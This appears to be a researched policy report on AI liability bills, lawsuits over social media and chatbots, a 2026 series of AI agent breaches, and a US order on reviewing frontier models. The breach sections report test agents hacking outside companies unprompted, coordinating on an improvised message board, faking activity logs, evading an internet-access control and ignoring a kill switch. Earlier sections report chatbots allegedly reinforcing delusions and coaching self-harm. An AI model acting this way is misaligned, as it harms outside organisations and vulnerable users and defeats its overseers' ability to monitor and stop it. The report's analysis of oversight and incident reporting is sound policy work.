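Suppose a doctor relies on a model that recommends a fatal dose of a drug. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient's family could argue in federal court that the model was a defective product. Under the RISE Act, they could sue the doctor for malpractice, but they usually could not sue a developer that had published the required documents unless it had been reckless or dishonest.

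The RISE Act would not protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist, because the terrorist would not be a professional serving a client. The AI LEAD Act could help victims of such an attack by establishing that AI is a product, but product liability often does not cover stolen models or models that a developer uses only internally. Neither bill requires developers to carry insurance or creates a fund for losses they cannot pay.

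## Lawsuits over social media and chatbots, 2022 to 2026

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Families and state attorneys general have been asking judges to accept much the same idea without a new statute, first in suits against social media companies and then in suits over chatbots.

### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. If a girl developed an eating disorder after seeing posts about extreme diets, her parents could try to sue the people who wrote the posts, but usually not the platform that showed them to her. Platforms also had a free speech defence, because the First Amendment protects many decisions about which speech to publish.

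Plaintiffs' lawyers responded by suing over things the companies had built or said themselves. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

In October 2022 a judicial panel sent the federal suits over social media addiction to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. A year later she ruled on the platforms feature by feature, letting plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls and poor age checks but holding that Section 230 protected endless feeds. She drew some very fine distinctions, such as letting plaintiffs sue because an app had no tool for limiting their own use, but not because it had no default time limit.

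Suing over misleading safety claims avoids both defences more easily. A company's assurance that its app is safe for children is the company's own statement, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. State consumer protection laws also let attorneys general seek penalties for such statements without proving that a particular feature injured a particular child.

### The verdicts of March 2026

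New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks that its platforms would harm children's mental health and expose them to sexual exploitation. He used the company's internal documents and testimony from former employees. On March 24, 2026, jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

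The next day a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal. The case was a test for many similar claims. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won the same $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion.

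New Mexico then argued that Meta had created a public nuisance. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard that part of the case without a jury, agreed on August 6. He compared the platforms' harm to children with pollution from factories, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people, which brought the total to $942 million. Meta's share price hardly moved, and the company said it would appeal. It can ask to postpone payment until the appeal is over, according to WTOP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

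### What Meta must pay and what it must change

Later that month, Meta settled with 48 states while the first four were trying their case against it in federal court. Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* puts the total at $18 billion over ten years, but WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the maximum at $17 billion.

| Case | Money | Main design changes | Appeal |
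|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | $6 million | None | Meta and Google said they would appeal |
| New Mexico child safety case | $942 million | Private Instagram accounts for minors, a 90-hour monthly limit, no messages from adults they aren't connected to | Meta said it would appeal |
| Settlement with 48 states | About $18 billion | A two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., an independent auditor | Meta agreed to the terms |

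An $18 billion payment spread over ten years is $1.8 billion a year, about 3% of Meta's 2025 profit of roughly $60 billion. Meta could pay that without changing how it treats teenagers, so the design terms probably matter more. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. The auditor may speak directly to the attorneys general, and an injunction bars Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features. The default time limit is the kind of feature that Gonzalez Rogers had said Section 230 barred plaintiffs from demanding. States can therefore win terms in a settlement that a judge might have no power to impose.

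Under the agreement, Meta's daily limit also falls to one hour and its payments rise if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules. Requiring the strictest measures only if Meta's rivals adopt them too reduces the risk that teenagers will move to another app.

Critics objected that the settlement leaves Meta's recommendations largely unchanged. Teenagers can turn off autoplay or choose a chronological feed, but neither is the default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, praised the measurable targets for age checks but complained that Meta could still define harm. Biedscheid had refused to order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

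On October 21, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Jurors had found 43,899,720 violations, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed $219 billion, but the judge reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation. The debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays.

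A higher court may reduce or reject the $25 billion award, but it shows how much a penalty can depend on the way violations are counted. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 200 times New Mexico's maximum, yet a developer that breaks one promise in its safety framework may have committed only one violation. An AI developer that misled millions of users about its safety tests might therefore face a larger penalty under an old consumer protection law than under SB 53.

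### Is a chatbot's answer speech or a product?

Section 230 is less useful to chatbot companies because a chatbot writes its own answers. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, relied on the First Amendment when Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in October 2024.

Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year after long conversations with the app's chatbots. She alleged that he had fallen in love with one of them, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the company neither offered help nor told her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

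Character.AI asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could raise its users' free speech rights but was not ready at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for her claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia could therefore argue that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages. Conway also let claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied part of the product.

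A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. Snap could remove its speed filter without changing any user's messages, but if a household assistant recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, the answer itself is the dangerous feature.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling in the Garcia case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them, so families who sue later will have to argue the same issue again.

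### Raine v. OpenAI and other suits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

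OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That defense may not help OpenAI much if the warnings stopped working when he needed them most. On the day the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The Raines also have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death. Suicide often has several causes, and many courts have traditionally treated it as a separate act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. A full record of the conversations could help a jury decide, and few earlier plaintiffs had such detailed evidence. But the jury would still have to judge what their son would have done without the chatbot.

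Three more families sued Character.AI and Google in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. That November, plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI on a single day, some over suicides and others over delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that she was plotting against him.

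States also began to sue. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that Character.AI encouraged suicide and exposed children to sexual content. Pennsylvania acted in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. The eight states claim that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws and created a public nuisance, according to *Eight US states sue OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT harms children* (Stanciuc, 2026).

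The states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states also cite OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho described the result as "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

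No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. All the incidents may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers, according to Arab News. The states replied that it was far from clear that the new version was any safer.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, it would be restricting a frontier developer's research before a catastrophe, which no state AI law currently does.

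### What an order on self-improving models would need

The states' consumer protection claims are a weak basis for a court order banning a line of research. If OpenAI misled the public about its safety tests, a judge could forbid the false statements or make the company run the tests it had advertised, but banning the research would go well beyond correcting a false statement.

Public nuisance is a better fit, because it lets a judge act before the harm occurs. For example, a judge could order a company to move explosives stored beside a school. But the states would have to show the immediate threat that an injunction requires. OpenAI would answer that a judge in Iowa should not control research in California, and that legislators should make a decision with such large national consequences. It could also cite the opioid cases in which the Oklahoma and Ohio supreme courts rejected ambitious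 nuisance claims.

The hacking incidents would be useful evidence that OpenAI's agents can act outside its control. They do not show that the company is close to building a model that improves itself, or that such a model would threaten people in the eight states. To show those things, the states would need internal research plans, test results on unreleased models, and experts who could connect the plans to the results. Discovery might produce the documents even if the judge later refused the order.

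An injunction would also have to be worded precisely enough for a company to tell what would violate it. "Models that can improve themselves" might cover any model that writes a few lines of code for its successor, or only one that designs and trains its successor without human help. "Aligned with human values" is even less clear. People disagree about values, and no existing test can confirm that a model shares them, so a judge who applied the condition literally would be imposing a ban.

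A workable order would be narrower and might require OpenAI to have people approve each new training run that a model had designed, and to stop if a named test showed that the model was trying to evade monitoring. The court would need a monitor with technical staff and access to unreleased models. The Meta settlement is a partial precedent for the monitor's role, although counting the hours teenagers spend on Instagram is much easier than judging whether a model is deceiving its testers. Eight judges could also each set different conditions unless the states coordinated their demands.

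Even a well-written order would bind only OpenAI. Its rivals could continue the same research, so the order might delay a dangerous model by just a few months.

A judge seems unlikely to grant the states' demand as written, but a settlement could include a weaker version. Meta and the tobacco companies accepted limits that a court might not have imposed. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta had similarly asked its rivals to adopt its new rules.

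### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can run out of money long before a catastrophe. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. CNA reported from the first hearing that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* puts its computing costs at $56.1 million from January to August, an average of $7 million a month. Its highest monthly revenue was $5.3 million. Character.AI would therefore have lost money even if nobody had sued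 it, though the suits and investigations probably made it harder to raise more money.

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. It also offered jobs to 66 employees at a combined $60 million a year. Those salaries go to the staff, not to the company's creditors. Much of an AI company's value is in its employees, who can leave before a court divides up the remaining assets.

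Forty attorneys general intervened two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. They had been investigating the company and had failed to agree on terms with it before the filing. They wanted any buyer to use better age checks, restrict minors' open-ended chats and remove characters that posed as doctors or therapists. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, but the states warned that a buyer could reverse this voluntary change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

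In November, a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, offered $10 million for the Character.AI platform, including users' conversations. By then 42 attorneys general were objecting and questioning who was behind the bid, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. The judge accepted the offer as the opening bid on November 24, after the company identified its backer as the investment fund Octave.

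Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid worth just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will go to the buyer. That promise may not cover every child, because the states believe poor age checks led the company to classify many minors as adults. Both sales still needed the judge's approval at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

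The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes Character.AI's request to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. This generally means that people with claims against the old company must seek payment from the sale money, not from the new owner. A penalty the size of New Mexico's first verdict, $375 million, would have been more than eight times the cash from the two sales.

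The families also had a richer defendant in Google. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for the founders and the licence, and much of that money went to Character.AI's investors. People injured by a start-up with no such partner could sue only the start-up.

### Did the lawsuits change the products?

| Change | Date | Evidence that litigation caused it |
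|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | Moderate: it came a month after the Raines sued |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | Moderate: several families had sued, but regulators and legislators were also acting |
| OpenAI introduces a ChatGPT version for teenagers | August 2026 | Weak: many suits were pending, but so were new laws |
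| Meta agrees to time limits and outside audits for minors' accounts | August 2026 | Strong: the settlement requires them |
| Character.AI excludes minors' accounts from its sale | December 2026 | Strong: 42 attorneys general had objected in court |

The evidence that lawsuits led companies to change their products is strongest where a company made a change under a court order or settlement. The timing of the voluntary changes suggests that lawsuits played a part, but companies faced other pressures at the same time. When Character.AI announced its restriction on under-18s in October 2025, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The FTC had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before, and California had just passed a law on them.

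The lawsuits contributed to some of those pressures. The Los Angeles Times credits the high-profile suits with prompting California's politicians to pass new chatbot bills, and Engstrom and Rabin think litigation often works this way. The changes also came much faster than with tobacco. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 13 months after Garcia sued, although the restriction works only on users the company correctly identifies as under 18.

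It is less clear how much safer the products became. In October 2026, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some protections in ChatGPT's teen version did not work as intended. In the group's tests, ChatGPT failed to recognise that a user was a child.

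## How firms, courts and governments responded to the 2026 AI agent breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests. Nobody appears to have suffered physical harm, so these incidents show how companies and governments handle a loss of control while the damage is still small.

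### How long OpenAI took to notice

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that dates its own warnings and decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert goes off during a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's security staff |
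| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline, then resumes testing on July 7 | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

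OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible nine days after the breach began. On July 17, before it knew this, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But by the time it compared findings with OpenAI on July 20, Hugging Face had already come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI might have admitted its role anyway, but it would have struggled to keep it secret.

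The missed warnings are more troubling than the nine days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not realise that agents had been using an improvised message board, although another team had seen an agent use it in late May. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. On August 24, OpenAI promised to share a technical report with "relevant government authorities" once its review was complete, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published the report two days later.

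### Later disclosures

Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the disclosure followed a review of unanticipated behaviour by its models, and the company said it had notified affected organisations. The disclosure is better evidence of openness than the July announcement, because this time OpenAI was not responding to a victim that had already gone public.

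### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped or delayed several kinds of work, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

| Step | How long it lasted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the family of models behind most of the attack | From late July, with any restart subject to new controls | Very little |
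| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August, with its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | Very little |
| OpenAI delays its Astra model | Until September 3 | The release date |
| Anthropic halts some hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Very little |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September until it is confident in new safeguards | Very little |
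| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given at the time | That the model did not appear |

No AI-specific law required any of these steps, and each company decided for itself when to resume. As with Anthropic's November delay, outsiders could not see whether training had stopped.

The August pause did not prevent another incident. On September 20, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a control on its internet access. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* also reports that an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch". OpenAI reported the September incident within about five days, faster than in July.

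OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the clearest act of restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, so OpenAI held it back over a problem only its own staff could see. But regulators and reporters were already watching, and OpenAI might have decided differently under less scrutiny.

On September 4, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws asked developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of their work, with outsiders verifying compliance. They said they were asking because AI would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

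### The outside review and its limits

OpenAI let three researchers examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 joining the attack. Two of the researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

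The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two, but it invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. It also gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work.

OpenAI also set the terms of the review, limiting it to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out the warning in May. The terms also excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes, so the researchers could not judge why it had missed the signs or whether the fixes would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

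They said they also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, they said, but they stood by their conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove that worry, because investigators would not need companies to invite them back.

### Whether California's law covered the breach

California's SB 53 was in force throughout but seems to have played little part. The breaches fell outside its rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One reason is that losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

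SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers might still apply, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could dispute whether the faked logs showed a high enough risk of catastrophe for the rule to apply. Mission Local reported that state lawmakers called it "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

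No SB 53 report about the breaches appears to have become public, but such reports are exempt from public records requests.

Even if SB 53 applied, a report on the July breach would not have been due until August 4, two weeks after OpenAI made it public. The law would have made more difference if it had required a report when staff saw agents reach the internet in late May. California would then have heard by about June 10, a month before the attack. Its officials could have asked why testing was continuing, though they could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

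OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that had only reached the internet without permission, which was the warning OpenAI missed. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

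### Federal inquiries

On September 30, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, called it the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Axios reported, however, that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

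Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry into OpenAI in September. He will be in the minority from January, but Congress will probably keep pursuing the subject after his inquiry ends, because Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signalled that their oversight will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new bipartisan House caucus also plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and inform Congress's response. It cannot issue subpoenas, so it would depend on its members' contacts and on what companies chose to tell them.

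### Subpoenas and state lawsuits

State attorneys general acted sooner. The Attorney General's Office of Alabama, one of the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in early August, issued a subpoena on August 24. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 demands, including records of any other break-in by an OpenAI model and documents showing all the losses from the July incident.

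Alabama also demanded the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those employees may be the best witnesses to what the company knew, but employees might not raise concerns in the future if they expect a state to collect their names. Alabama had itself joined the other states in telling OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. The subpoena relies on one consumer protection statute and cites no law on data breaches, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

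California served its own subpoena at the end of September. Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it. Eight other states cited the hacking when they sued over ChatGPT in October.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Its complaint about being singled out is fair, but it is a weak defence because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

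California wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge could enforce those measures more easily than the ban on some self-improving models that the other states want.

The state also seeks $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. It could owe far more over the allegation that it misled the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the company had assured people its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court found that this had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

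### What a breached company can claim

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The main federal hacking statute lets victims sue, but it generally requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to do so. A negligence claim would fit better, but courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which might include the cost of investigating a breach and replacing passwords.

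Hugging Face also has commercial reasons for restraint, since OpenAI is its customer. A hospital or a bank might be less forgiving.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

On one reading, the system worked. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, shut down the models involved and let outsiders look at the evidence. Anthropic and Meta then came forward too. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused valuable work, and all this happened before anyone was seriously hurt.

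The other reading is that the public was lucky. The July attack came to light because Hugging Face caught it, and a less capable victim might never have noticed. OpenAI had already passed over warnings in May, June and early July, which no outsider had a right to see. One of the researchers who investigated the attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

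The evidence so far fits the second reading better. Publicity seems to have made the companies more open and cautious, but it came only after an attack had succeeded, which could be too late in a more dangerous incident.

More evidence could change this judgement. For each incident, investigators would need to know when anyone at the company first saw a sign of it, when the company told the victim, and whether the victim already knew. If companies usually found breaches before the victims did and reported them within days, the Hugging Face case would look like an exception. California and Alabama may be able to get those dates through their subpoenas.

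METR has also called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would examine whether the agents learned to misbehave in particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause.

An estimate of how many incidents companies miss would also help. Suppose OpenAI's list contains 80 incidents and an outside team, searching the same records independently, finds 60. If 48 of those 60 are on OpenAI's list, the company catches about 80% of incidents and the true total is around 100. If only 20 are on it, the company catches about a third and the total is around 240. Both searches would probably miss the incidents that agents had hidden best, so the true total could be higher.

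## The June 2026 order and the White House Accord

President Trump had spent more than a year removing federal AI rules when his officials began planning to examine the most powerful models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) links the change to a new class of models that could find software security flaws extraordinarily fast. Anthropic had withheld one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public over safety concerns. Its rivals were building similar models, and in February OpenAI had rated one of its own models a "high" cybersecurity risk.

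Such a model could find security flaws in a bank's systems, which the bank could repair or a criminal could use to break in. Officials therefore wanted defenders to have it first. The government also wanted these models for its own work, and on June 5, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

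Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the plans a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instead presents the resulting order as a continuation of Trump's deregulation.

In May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to Newsday. He signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks later, on June 2. The May draft had asked developers for up to 90 days of early access, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the final version asked for 30. In such a close race, a developer that had to wait 90 days could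 have lost its lead.

### How the review works

The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can hack, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
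3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The order puts the 30 days before a model's release to partners, though some news reports describe them as the last month before public release. If a developer handed over a model on March 1 and partners received it on March 31, the public might wait several more weeks while the partners repaired their systems. The order doesn't set a length for that stage.

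Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. A developer can therefore skip the review, or complete it and release the model whatever the government found. But the clause limits only Section 3, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two Anthropic models. A developer might therefore reasonably worry about what officials would do with the results of a voluntary test.

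The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could also miss dangers if developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short. It added that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thought the order would have lasting effects, even though it is voluntary, because of the institutions it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). If Congress later made the review compulsory, much of the system for it would already exist.

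### Who takes part

The 60 days ended on Saturday, August 1. On Monday the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The agencies seem to have roughly met their deadline, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework contains everything the order required.

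On August 4, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. It is unclear which models the government has since reviewed.

According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. During the review, the government logs all access to the model and may limit access by the developer's own staff. That could reduce the risk from internal use for a month, but the review would come too late to prevent a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing.

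The framework appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. American companies that publish their weights worry that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

People who usually disagree about AI policy criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that the rulebook could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the list of participating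 companies. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What CAISI tests now

CAISI has only a supporting role in this review. The order puts the NSA's director in charge of designating models and lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the bodies to consult. Representative Lori Trahan objected that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

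CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence". Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require anyone to publish the test results.

The centre's most detailed recent work on testing is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that the questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale has a financial interest in how the government tests models, because it sells data and testing to AI developers and Meta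 bought 49% of it in 2025.

On October 16 the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling breaches during training and tests. Developers should let agents reach only approved network addresses and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should also report near misses to the government. Such a report could have covered the warning that OpenAI missed in late May.

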